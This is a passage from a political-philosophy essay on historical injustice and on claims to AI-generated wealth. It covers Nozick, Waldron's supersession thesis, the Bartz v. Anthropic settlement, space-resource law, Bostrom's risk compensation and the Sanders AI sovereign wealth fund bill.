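Under the second aim, which is Nozick's, the answer depends on how much each generation would have saved. Suppose the victim's family could have earned 5 percent a year but would have spent four fifths of that. The $100 would then have grown by 1 percent a year, and the present heirs would have lost $520. To reach $329,000, we have to assume that five or six generations would have spent none of the returns. Cowen concludes that no rate is strictly correct, and that courts must decide directly how much to transfer and why. Cowen (2002) later described the paper as an argument for less than full compounding.

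Cowen's point about saving is hard to answer if the aim is to restore what the heirs lost. But if the thief's family saved everything and now has the full $329,000, it could pay $520 and still keep more than $328,000 that grew out of the theft. Courts sometimes make a wrongdoer hand over his profits, even when they exceed the victim's loss, so that theft isn't profitable. Cowen notes that returning a stolen asset has a similar effect, since the victims' heirs receive whatever value it gained in the takers' hands. A follower of Nozick must therefore decide whether rectification means making up the victim's loss or taking away the thief's gain. The two amounts may be close after a few years, but after 166 years one can be hundreds of times the other.

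### The American racial wealth gap

The best long-run evidence on how far the effects of an initial wrong persist comes from the United States. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines census data, early state tax records and surveys of household finances to compare the average wealth of white and Black Americans from 1860 to 2020. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Exploring 160 Years of the Black-White Wealth Gap*, the average white American had almost 60 times as much wealth as the average Black American in 1860, when about 90 percent of Black Americans were enslaved. The ratio had fallen below 30 by 1870. It was about 10 in 1920 and 7 in the 1950s, and is about 6 now.

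The rapid early fall is partly arithmetic. If one family has 60 units and another has 1, and each saves 1 more, the ratio drops from 60 to 30.5 even though the richer family is still 59 units ahead. Later savings of the same size change the ratio much less.

Derenoncourt and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how fast the wealth gap between Black and white Americans would have closed under equal conditions. In the model, each group's wealth in the next period depends on what it has now, how much its assets rise in price and how much of its income it saves. If both groups had faced the same conditions for building wealth from Emancipation onwards, the model implies that they would still be far from equal today, because they started so far apart. The actual gap closed more slowly than that, and progress stalled after 1950. Since the 1980s the gap has widened again, because Black incomes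 stopped catching up and capital gains went mostly to white households, who hold more of their wealth in shares.

This is evidence against the hope that the effects of a great wrong disappear within a few generations. The comparison with equal conditions excludes later discrimination, and the unequal start that slavery created still has a visible effect 150 years later. The result also suggests that the victims' descendants did not lose their claims by failing to take reasonable opportunities, since no plausible amount of effort under equal conditions would have closed the gap by now.

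The study shows that the past still affects who owns what, but the 6 to 1 ratio does not measure how much is owed. It compares averages, and many white and Black Americans descend from people who immigrated long after 1865. It also does not describe a world without slavery, in which most of the enslaved people's ancestors would have stayed in Africa. Anyone calculating a debt from the study would have to choose a baseline, as Nozick's rule requires.

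The gap narrowed, to the extent it did, largely because people saved from their wages. A society that waits for it to close by itself is therefore relying on income that full automation would remove. The ratio would then stay at 6 under the conditions in which Trammell and Patel expect inequality to stabilise.

### Waldron's waterholes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that a change in circumstances can make an unjust holding just. He calls this supersession. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he explains it with a story about groups living on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole.

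At first there is enough water for everyone, so each group may fairly keep the others away from its own hole. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except group G's. Waldron thinks G must now share with its thirsty neighbours, although it acquired the waterhole justly. In a second version, group F had already forced its way into G's waterhole out of greed, while F's own was still full. That was unjust, but once the other holes dry up, F has a right to the water, and G would act unjustly if it drove F out.

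In a third version, the invasion itself strands F. If F's members had stayed at home, they could have walked to another waterhole further west when theirs dried up, but the journey from G's waterhole is too long. To the objection that the invaders deserve their thirst, Waldron replies that their infant children took no part in the invasion and would die on the way.

Waldron's real-world example is New Zealand. The British Crown bought most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu people for just over £14,750 and left them 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. But the country's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and the settlers' descendants have no other country that would take them in. Waldron does not find it credible that justice now requires anything like the distribution of 1840.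 He still thinks the victims' descendants are due apologies and at least symbolic compensation.

Waldron does not claim that time alone cures injustice, so anyone who relies on his argument has to show which circumstances changed and why they matter. He considers Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which he thinks were established unjustly. He finds that the settlers fail the main condition because they are not stranded. They live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back. He also mentions that attachments change. People build their lives around what they possess, while those who lost it have had to find another way to live, so a stolen farm may come to matter more to the thief's grandchildren than to the victim's.

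Lost attachment is a weaker reason than thirst for setting aside an old claim, because the theft itself caused the victim's family to lose its attachment. A thief who kept the farm long enough would profit from that loss. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron proves only that unjust distributions may become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, asks who decides which changes in circumstances count. If only the settlers' ideas of property and need decide the matter, the people who lost the land have no say in whether the wrong against them continues.

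The first waterhole story is a problem for anyone who wants to use Waldron's argument to protect existing holdings, because G did nothing wrong and still had to share. If the owners of the machines tell the descendants of slaves that circumstances have changed since 1865, they accept that changed circumstances can override a claim based on history. Someone whose labour has just become worthless could then argue that the owners must share, as G had to. A consistent follower of Nozick could concede this only in extreme cases, where Nozick's proviso limits what owners may do, and would have to reject the rest of Waldron's argument, including its conclusion that old wrongs may no longer undermine present holdings.

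### Simmons: a claim can shrink without ending

John Simmons accepts that circumstances matter but denies that they cancel a historical claim. In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (1995), he gives a limited defence of the idea that people's rights to things depend on how they acquired them. He thinks people can make particular things their own by working them into their lives and projects, but only up to a fair share. A fair share becomes smaller when more people need to live from the same resources.

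Suppose a tribe of 100 people uses all 1,000 acres of an island, and 900 innocent castaways wash ashore. If fair shares are equal, the tribe must give up 900 acres but may keep 100 acres of the land it has always used, including its burial ground. Now suppose instead that the newcomers seize the whole island by force. On Simmons's view, the tribe still has a right to its 100 acres of that land, and giving the tribe flats on the mainland would not satisfy that right. The newcomers' descendants need somewhere to live, as Waldron rightly says, but their need does not justify keeping the whole island.

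Simmons also answers the objection that nobody can know what would have happened without the theft. Some facts are uncertain, but we can be confident that a people whose way of life depended on their land would not have freely sold so much of it that they could no longer live that way.

His position fits land better than money. If everyone's fair share is the same size, history only determines which acres the tribe gets. That matters a great deal for a burial ground but hardly at all for shares in an index fund, which are interchangeable. For most of the wealth at the AI transition, then, the tribe's right to a fair share would differ little from anyone else's, apart from any compensation for the years it went without one.

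### Returning the thing and paying for the wrong

More recent replies focus on that compensation. Caleb Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021) distinguishes restitution (giving back the thing itself) from reparation (making up for the wrong in other ways). F may have a right to stay at the waterhole and still owe G something for the years when F drank there by force while their own waterhole was full. Waldron has since accepted that his argument applies to restitution and does not cancel compensation for the original wrong.

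Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, thinks Harrison is right to separate the two but finds Harrison's basis for reparation weak. Harrison bases the claim on injury, meaning that the wrong left someone worse off. But a wrong as large as the slave trade changed who met whom and when they had children, so without it none of the Black Americans now alive would exist. It therefore can't have left them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem. Cause and effect are also hard to trace over so many years, because countless later events might have produced the same poverty.

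Lambrecht therefore bases the claim on the wrong rather than on the injury. A man who breaks into a house and sleeps in the absent owner's bed wrongs her even if he leaves no trace and she never finds out. If being wronged is enough to support a claim to redress, nobody has to show that a living person would otherwise have been better off. This also explains why the prosperous grandchild of people who fled a pogrom might still have a claim.

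It is less obvious how a theft in 1860 can wrong a woman born in 1990. The most promising answer is that she inherits the claim, just as she could inherit a bank deposit. If a bank had refused to repay her great-great-grandfather, it could not defend itself by proving that she would never have been born if he had got his money. But inherited claims belong to particular heirs, so people would need family records that slavery often destroyed. And while Lambrecht's argument answers Waldron's objection, it leaves open Cowen's question of how much anyone should pay.

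### The books that trained the models

The AI industry has a much younger case, in which most of the victims are alive and the records exist. Companies trained their language models on millions of books, usually without asking the authors. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether this was fair use under American copyright law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence that the training hurt their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

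Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files. The payment was for acquiring the copies illegally and was not a licence fee for training, which Alsup had already found lawful.

Whether the settlement gives Anthropic a rightful claim to its later profits depends on what the company should have done instead. If it should have bought one copy of each book in the settlement, that would have cost about $10 million at $20 a copy, and authors would have received a small part of the money. The settlement is more than 150 times that cost. If the models would have turned out the same with purchased copies, Anthropic has paid for its wrong many times over and is entitled to the profits.

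But buying and scanning millions of books takes time, and investors' valuation of Anthropic roughly tripled in six months of 2025. A start only a few months earlier could therefore be worth far more than $1.5 billion. Nobody has shown how much time the piracy saved. If it did give the company a lead, Nozick's test could awkwardly award the resulting profits to a competitor that had bought its books, because the authors would not have had those profits without the piracy.

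Authors have a much larger claim if they were entitled to refuse the use of their books for training. In that case AI companies should have negotiated licences, and paying for the copies would leave the main debt unpaid. The fair-use rulings don't settle this for a follower of Nozick, who thinks law can fail to protect what people own. They matter more to someone who agrees with Murphy and Nagel that copyright is whatever the law makes it. It is also unclear whether training takes anything from authors, since they keep their books and anyone may learn from a book they have bought. The best reason to think it does is that the models can produce competing books in quantities no human reader could.

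The authors' consent supports the company's case to some extent, since they could have left the settlement and sued on their own, and those who took the money gave up the claims it covered. But they decided after a judge had ruled that training was lawful, which lowered the price they could ask. The settlement also left out books without a timely American copyright registration, so many foreign authors received nothing. The $1.5 billion is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has settled with the included authors for the piracy, but it is weak evidence about whether the company owes anything else.

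### If the transition makes holdings harder to revise

A critic may say that Waldron's supersession argument rewards anybody who commits an injustice and holds on for long enough, and a company that expected this would try to entrench itself quickly. Waldron replies that his argument gives nobody a reason to permit or tolerate an injustice now, and that people should stop or reverse a wrong while it is recent. But he refuses to call a holding unjust once it has become just, even to deter others, because that would deny the people who then depend on it what justice gives them. He adds that if people can foresee that a wrong will become impossible to correct, the victims may despair, which makes the wrong worse and strengthens the case for acting early.

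If the AI transition will make holdings much harder to revise, Waldron's argument gives people more reason to settle old claims before it. Legal protection makes this more urgent, because people build their lives around what the law protects. Waldron warns that a government that wrongly supports a possession at first may later find that continuing to support it has become the only just course. Bostrom's proposed treaties, which would guarantee AI investors against expropriation, would lead investors to rely on their holdings in the same way.

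After the transition, the argument would depend on why the holdings had become hard to revise. Waldron would have a strong reason to leave them in place if millions of people depended on them for pensions and food. But if the owners had merely put their data centres beyond the reach of any court, the waterhole story would not make their title just. Waldron also discusses a version, based on Hume, in which a new balance of force eventually determines what counts as property. He points out that, under that argument, people who rely on force to establish their holdings have no grounds for complaint when others use force against them.

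Abundance would weaken the case for supersession further. F may stay at G's waterhole because it has nowhere else to drink, and Waldron says this permission lasts only until F can practicably move. If AI made the economy many times richer, people holding wrongly acquired wealth would likewise have other ways to meet their needs. In the earlier example, A held 750 units and owed B 250 because of a grandfather's theft. A could pay the whole debt and still have more than eight times the original 60, so A could not justify keeping the 250 on grounds of need. B might no longer be poor either, but B's claim never depended on poverty.

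Delay would still be dangerous, because disputes about amounts would grow with the economy. An unpaid claim of $100 grows to $134 in ten years at 3 percent a year, and to about $1,380 at 30 percent. If all wealth grows equally fast, the claim remains the same share of the total. But if the two sides disagree about whether the victims would have saved their returns, their figures differ by $34 in the first case and about $1,280 in the second. By then the people who owe the money may also have much more power to refuse.

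If a claim is paid early in cash, a family that spends the money will have no share in the growth that follows. Assets would protect it better. When New Zealand settled with Ngāi Tahu in 1998, the tribe received NZ$170 million, only about five dollars for each acre it had lost, but it invested the money and its holdings have since grown to well over a billion dollars. If a claim is too complicated to settle before the transition, a legislature could at least exclude it from any guarantee it gives to existing owners, so that a court could still hear it later.

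## Who has a claim to the wealth that advanced AI adds

Someone can be fully entitled to keep what they have, such as A's original 60 units, without being entitled to most of the wealth that comes later. Nozick would reply that most of the new wealth already has owners. That may be true of the profits from a data centre. But advanced AI would also give people access to things that nobody owns yet, such as metal in asteroids, sunlight in empty space and future inventions. Owning a data centre doesn't by itself entitle anyone to these things, so claims to them need a separate argument.

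### Returns on what people already own

The owners of a data centre can argue that they have a claim to the wealth it adds because they paid for it when it might have failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and forecasts put worldwide AI investment in 2026 above $1 trillion. Investors in canals, railways and the first internet companies often overspent and lost heavily.

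A law that takes a share of successful companies costs investors more than it appears. Suppose an investor puts 10 units into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth becomes worth 200, so she has doubled her money. If the government then takes half of the tenth company, she is left with the 100 she invested and no profit. Investors can fairly object to a rule that takes a share of their gains without deducting their losses. They have less reason to object to a 50 percent tax on profit after losses, which would leave her with a profit of 50.

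People who claim a share for the public reply that the owners of AI models never paid for everything that went into them. Governments and universities supported research on neural networks for decades before it made money. Engineers relied on centuries of mathematics and on software that volunteers gave away, and the models learned from text, pictures and music that millions of people had made. Sen. Bernie Sanders calls "the collective knowledge of humanity" the foundation of AI in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office.

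Nozick answered claims like this in general by arguing that if I give you a book, I can't then take money from you to pay for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on. Mathematicians who publish a theorem have also given it away, and governments publish research partly so that companies will use it. This argument is weaker for training data, because AI companies collected books themselves, usually without asking.

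Even if the writers have a claim, their share of the profit is hard to determine. Suppose a model is worth 100 and needs both a company's computers and a body of human writing, each useless without the other. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, gives each contributor the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could arrive. If one association controls all the writing, it arrives last in half of the orders, so it and the company get 50 each. If a hundred separate libraries hold the writing and any one of them would be enough, the company adds the full 100 unless it arrives before every library, which happens in 1 out of 101 cases. It therefore gets about 99, and each library about 0.01.

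Both cases require the computers and some writing, but the results differ because the libraries can replace one another. Real authors are in much the same position, since a model would hardly change if any one of them withdrew. Supporters of public ownership treat humanity as a single contributor, while a market treats each author separately. Neither is obviously the right way to measure the authors' contribution, and the choice between them can shift almost half of the value.

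### Nozick's proviso on taking what nobody owns

John Locke thought people could take unowned land as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. Nozick noticed that a strict reading would forbid anyone to own anything scarce. Suppose Z finds no land left. Y, who took the last plot, failed to leave enough for Z, so Y should not have taken it. But then X, who took the plot before that, left Y with nothing he was allowed to take, so X acted wrongly too. The same reasoning applies to everyone before X, back to the first person who took land.

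To avoid this result, Nozick distinguishes two losses to B when A fences a field. B can no longer make the field his own, and he may no longer be able to use it, for instance to gather berries. Nozick's Lockean proviso counts only the loss of use. A can make up for that loss, so the taking is permissible if B ends up no worse off overall than if the field had stayed open to everyone.

The proviso forbids anyone to take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. An owner whose waterhole becomes the only one because the others dry up may not do so either. Nor may the owner of an island order a castaway back into the sea. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from plentiful ingredients may refuse to sell it, even to patients who will die without it, because they are no worse off than if he had never made it.

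Nozick believed that a free market would hardly ever break the proviso, because he compared people's lives under private property with their lives in a world where nobody owned land or resources. People in that world would be very poor, since few would plant crops that anyone could pick. Almost any job in a modern economy provides a better living than people would have there.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares taking land only with leaving it unowned. Suppose A and B can each gather 10 units of food from open land. A fences all of it, organises the farming and raises the total to 30. He pays B 11 and keeps 19. The proviso allows this because B has gained 1 unit. But if B had fenced the land first, B might have had the 19. If they had owned the land jointly, A would have needed B's agreement, and they might have settled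 on 15 each. Nozick gives no good reason why B should have to accept 11 just because it is more than 10.

Full automation might make the proviso matter more than Nozick expected. A person with no property and no saleable skills could be worse off than a forager, because other people would own all the places she could have foraged. The owners would then owe her compensation, but only enough to raise her to a forager's standard of living. The early socialist Charles Fourier proposed a guaranteed minimum for everyone to replace the lost freedom to hunt and gather. Nozick thought that went too far, and would have compensated only people whom civilisation had left worse off overall.

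The same reasoning could give owners of inventions less than present law does. An inventor deprives others of nothing they would have had without her, so Nozick lets her control her invention. But somebody else would often have found it later, and from then on her patent would leave others worse off. Nozick therefore wanted patents to expire around when an independent inventor would have succeeded. Patents now usually last twenty years. If several companies' AI systems would discover the same drug within a month of one another, his argument supports a patent of about a month.

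### Equal claims to natural resources

Left-libertarians disagree about what counts as an equal claim to natural resources. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), gives each person an equal share of their value. Anyone who holds more pays the excess into a worldwide fund for people who hold less. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), argues that everyone should be able to acquire a share that gives them an equal chance of a good life, so a disabled woman might be due a larger share. Vallentyne, who has defended left-libertarianism jointly with both of them, has set out several ways to measure an equal share.

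Nozick's view is very different. Suppose one person, A, in a world of ten spends 200 units on robots that bring back metal worth 1,000 from an asteroid. The proviso lets A keep the whole profit of 800, because the other nine were getting nothing from the asteroid and had no way to reach it.

In Steiner's view, A owns the robots and what they add, but not the value the asteroid had before anyone mined it. If rival companies could have mined it at the same cost and would have accepted a profit of 100, they would have bid up to 700 for the right to mine it. A then owes the fund 700, and each of the ten people, including A, receives 70 from it.

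| | A's final gain | Gain for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | 800 | 0 |
| Steiner | 170 | 70 |

A still makes a profit, so he has a reason to go. But the 700 depends on other bidders. If A's company is so far ahead that nobody else could reach the asteroid, nobody will bid against it, and an auction might raise almost nothing. The companies with the largest lead would then owe the least. The fund could set a minimum price or lease the asteroid for a few years at a time, but it would then be acting as an owner. An owner's right to refuse a sale is a stronger claim than a right to an equal share of the market value.

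Natural resources provide 5 percent of world income today, or roughly $700 a year for each person. This share might rise if machines can do all the work, including building more machines, because land, energy and raw materials could become the main limits on production. A left-libertarian tax that looks modest now would then take a large part of the economy.

### What the law says about space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), which all the major space powers have joined, provides that outer space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty" or by use, occupation or any other means. It does not mention companies. Most lawyers think that companies can't own land on the Moon either, since no state has the authority to grant them title and the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do. They disagree more about whether a company owns material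 that it digs up and takes away, the way a fishing crew owns the fish it catches in the open ocean, which no country owns.

The United States adopted the view that extraction is like fishing. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets Americans own and sell resources they recover from asteroids or elsewhere in space, subject to the country's international obligations, but disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, likewise hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. More than fifty countries have now signed, though China and Russia have not.

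The American statute resembles Nozick's theory in letting whoever extracts a resource keep it without paying everyone else. The Moon Agreement of 1979 is closer to Steiner's view. It calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and requires countries to share the benefits fairly, but fewer than twenty countries have ever joined, and none of them is a leading space power. The Outer Space Treaty says that countries should explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but it requires no payment.

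None of these agreements settles what happens when extraction uses up the whole object. A company could use robots to dismantle an asteroid and sell every piece without ever claiming to own it, leaving nothing for anyone else. The law is also unclear about a swarm of solar panels that captures most of the Sun's light. The Artemis Accords let countries announce safety zones around their operations, where others are expected to coordinate with them. A safety zone around one of the few lunar craters with accessible ice could keep others out much as a fence around Nozick's waterhole would, and his proviso might then restrict whoever controls the zone more than the law does.

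### Payment for being put at risk

Bostrom and colleagues offer another reason to share the gains, even if every owner is fully entitled to what they own. They think the move to superintelligent AI carries some risk of human extinction, which everyone bears whether or not they agreed to it. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die from it. They argue that fairness therefore requires giving her "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things go well.

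Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by others' activities, especially if nobody could compensate them after the harm. A factory that might explode can ordinarily insure itself and pay its neighbours afterwards, but a company that might kill everyone would have nobody left to pay, so any compensation has to be for the risk itself and reach people who survive it. They warn against applying the principle so strictly that it discourages useful experiments, which often benefit strangers too.

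The principle covers the farmers whom private insurance would leave out, because they have a claim without offering anything in return. A follower of Nozick would also find it hard to dismiss, since Nozick takes people's rights over their own lives very seriously. But "commensurate" doesn't specify an amount. Suppose we value preventing one death at $10 million, somewhat less than American regulators do, and put the risk of death at 1 percent. Each person is then owed $100,000, and the whole world about $820 trillion, or roughly seven times what it produces in a year. If the risk is 0.1 percent, these amounts are a tenth as large.

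Regulators in poor countries often use much lower values for a life, because people there can afford to spend less on safety. At $200,000 a life, the developers would owe the girl in Azerbaijan $2,000 for the same 1 percent risk that earned an American $100,000. Using the same value for everyone avoids this gap, but then the calculation no longer measures what people would pay to avoid the danger. If AI cures a disease that would have killed her, the developers could also argue that they have already compensated her. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open. The principle supports their conclusion that everyone should get some share more strongly than it supports any particular share.

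Compensation also sets a price on the danger without people's consent. Someone who would refuse the risk for any amount of money gets the same payment as someone who welcomes it. The payment is better than nothing for her, but it doesn't show that the developers were entitled to go ahead.

### A small share of a very large economy

A second argument by Bostrom and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties because it requires sharing only a small part of world output. Suppose the economy grew until 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the payments would total $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 75 times world output in 2017 at market exchange rates, or about 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries.

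In 2017 the same 5 percent would have given each person only about $530, and giving everyone $40,000 would have cost almost four times what the world produced that year. Growth of 50 to 75 times takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. At 30 percent growth a year, they would take about sixteen years. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that an economy run by machines with human-level intelligence might double every year or even every month.

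Bostrom and colleagues conclude that if advanced AI makes the world very rich, it matters more that the rich are not completely selfish than how generous they are. If a very rich country could end poverty everywhere with 0.1 percent of its output, giving that first 0.1 percent would do far more good than raising the share from 0.1 to 10 percent. They call this aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity, and extend it to other inexpensive goals that hardly anyone opposes, such as better treatment of animals.

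Relying on the rich to do this voluntarily would be a mistake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year. Their giving is around 6 percent of that income, close to the 5 percent that Bostrom and colleagues need, but much of it goes to universities, museums and other causes rather than to the poorest people. Forethought also finds little sign that people give away a larger fraction as they get richer. A tax or a legal right to the income would be safer than charity.

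### What plenty leaves unsettled

Even if everyone had $40,000 a year, people could still disagree about who gets a particular house by a lake. Growth doesn't create more copies of a particular place or more originals of a famous painting, and it can't give everyone more influence than everyone else. Forethought also points to people who could always use more resources for their aims. One person may want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand. Another may want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or believe that morality requires filling them with as many happy lives as possible. To such a person, three quarters of the galaxies are worth 50% more than half of them, however many there are.

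Trade could settle many of these disagreements. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, both could get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could also pay others to treat those minds well, as long as the others had to give up little to do so.

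Such trade works because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. But two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes have little to trade. Threats could make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources, and he may lose either way. Forethought accepts that the results of trade also depend heavily on the baseline and on each side's power, so much of the unfairness in the starting distribution carries over.

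The number of people who own the resources may also matter. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its main example, a million people own one galaxy each. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulations of himself or with something everyone values, such as a civilisation of flourishing people, but he values the simulations a thousand times as much. Acting separately, they all choose the simulations. If they all switched, there would be a million galaxies of something each owner values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by his own values.

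The agreement is no longer attractive when only a few people own the same million galaxies. In the table, one galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, and one galaxy of a person's own simulations is worth 1,000 to that person.

| Number of owners | Galaxies each | Value to each owner of own simulations | Value to each owner if all fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
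| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If all owners switched from keeping their galaxies to paying for a shared good, each would gain in a group of a million but lose in a group of ten. Even in the larger group, each would most like to keep his own galaxy while the others pay. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people prevent this with contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely and letting a government tax everyone for the shared goods they vote for.

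So a rule that protected property completely could leave all the owners worse off by their own standards, though this depends on what they want. If they spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes whatever the price, as some evidence on present behaviour suggests, coordination wouldn't increase that spending. With other preferences, spreading resources more widely could reduce moral spending. All of this concerns what the owners want, so it gives nothing directly to people who own no galaxies.

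### A proposal to take half the shares

On 18 June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill in the US Senate to make the public an owner of the largest AI companies. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the government would take half of the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares. Smaller companies would owe half of their shares once they reached the threshold, and companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business.

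The shares would go into a fund, which Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion. Each year it would pay 5 percent of its value to the Treasury, for direct payments and services such as healthcare and housing. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and they would manage the fund and vote its shares.

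Under the bill, AI shareholders would not keep even the present value of their shares, since they would lose half of what they hold on the day of the transfer. An alternative would let them keep today's value and give the public half of any growth. The table compares the two for a company worth 100 today.

| Later value of the company | Public's part if it takes half the shares now | Public's part if it takes half of later growth |
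|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 |

Letting existing shareholders keep the current value of AI companies would cost the public a tenth of its part if the companies grow tenfold, and all of it if they don't grow. Someone who expects enormous growth therefore has little reason to insist on taking existing shares, and could avoid some of the legal trouble by leaving them alone. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

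Sanders argues that AI grew out of human knowledge, a public resource, so half of its value never belonged to the shareholders alone. He compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. The objection has some force, because the governments of Norway and Alaska owned or controlled the oil before companies drilled for it, whereas OpenAI's shares already have owners. The comparison works only if human knowledge belongs to the public in the way that the oil did.

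Even if it does, the argument doesn't show that the public's share should be half, or that a company that rents out data centres should give up as much as one that trained its models on millions of books. And if the knowledge came from humanity, people outside America have a claim too. Dividing the same $350 billion among everyone on Earth would give each person about $43 a year.

Other proposals start from the owners' consent. President Trump has discussed voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and a 5 percent dividend on that would pay each American about $9 a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5 percent of their shares, according to a Financial Times report described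 in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake. Policymakers and companies would work out the details together, according to the plan as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The baseline the fund assumed would depend on whether it bought its first shares, received them as gifts or took them by law.

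Trammell would rather the government bought AI shares for everyone. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he suggests funding the purchase with a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and hopes that populists won't expropriate a particular well-known company. The owners would receive the full market price, so the purchase itself would redistribute nothing, as with late buyers under Bostrom's plan. People with little would gain only if their shares were worth more than the tax they paid.

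It also matters whether citizens own the shares themselves. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, worries that people who live on a government cheque would depend on whoever is in office. He thinks owning shares would make them more secure, although the government would have to guess which companies will succeed. Under Sanders's bill, citizens would get no shares of their own, and Congress could later spend the money on something else.

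Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would keep taxing a company that moves if its managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. A new company founded abroad by different investors would escape the tax. Government ownership could also weaken regulation because, as Axios notes, even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The commissioners would control half the votes in every large American AI company, and they would have to both promote public safety and keep the fund solvent.

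## Whether political power can be defended in the way property is

A share in an AI company usually carries a vote as well as a claim to profits. One shareholder can profit without making anyone else poorer, but can't gain control without others losing it. If A has 60 of a company's 80 votes and B has 20, A wins every vote and has all of the control. Growth can make B richer, but doubling everyone's votes would still leave B with no control. Governments have this kind of power over citizens, and strong states have some of it over weak ones. Anyone who wants the existing distribution to be the default has to defend that power too.

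### When seats in Parliament were property

People used to buy and inherit political power much as they did houses. Until 1832, whoever owned the land at Old Sarum, a deserted hill in southern England, could in effect choose two members of Parliament. When the British and Irish parliaments agreed to merge in 1800, more than 80 Irish boroughs lost their seats, and the government paid £15,000 in compensation for each, mostly to the patrons who had controlled them.

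The Reform Act of 1832 abolished 56 English boroughs, including Old Sarum, and paid their patrons nothing. Its supporters argued that the right to choose a member of Parliament was a trust for the public's benefit, so ending it took nobody's property. A year later, the Parliament elected under the new rules compensated slaveholders, still treating power over a slave as property.

### Why authority needs more than a good title

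Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, provides much of the defence that the idea of a trust needs by separating two questions about states. A kind of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than any feasible way of living without a state. A particular state is legitimate if it has the exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects and to force them to comply. An insurance company may be honest, cheap and good for its customers, but that doesn't entitle it to sign people up against their will and bill them. Following Locke, Simmons thinks a state likewise gains the right to rule a person only through its dealings with her, normally through her free consent.

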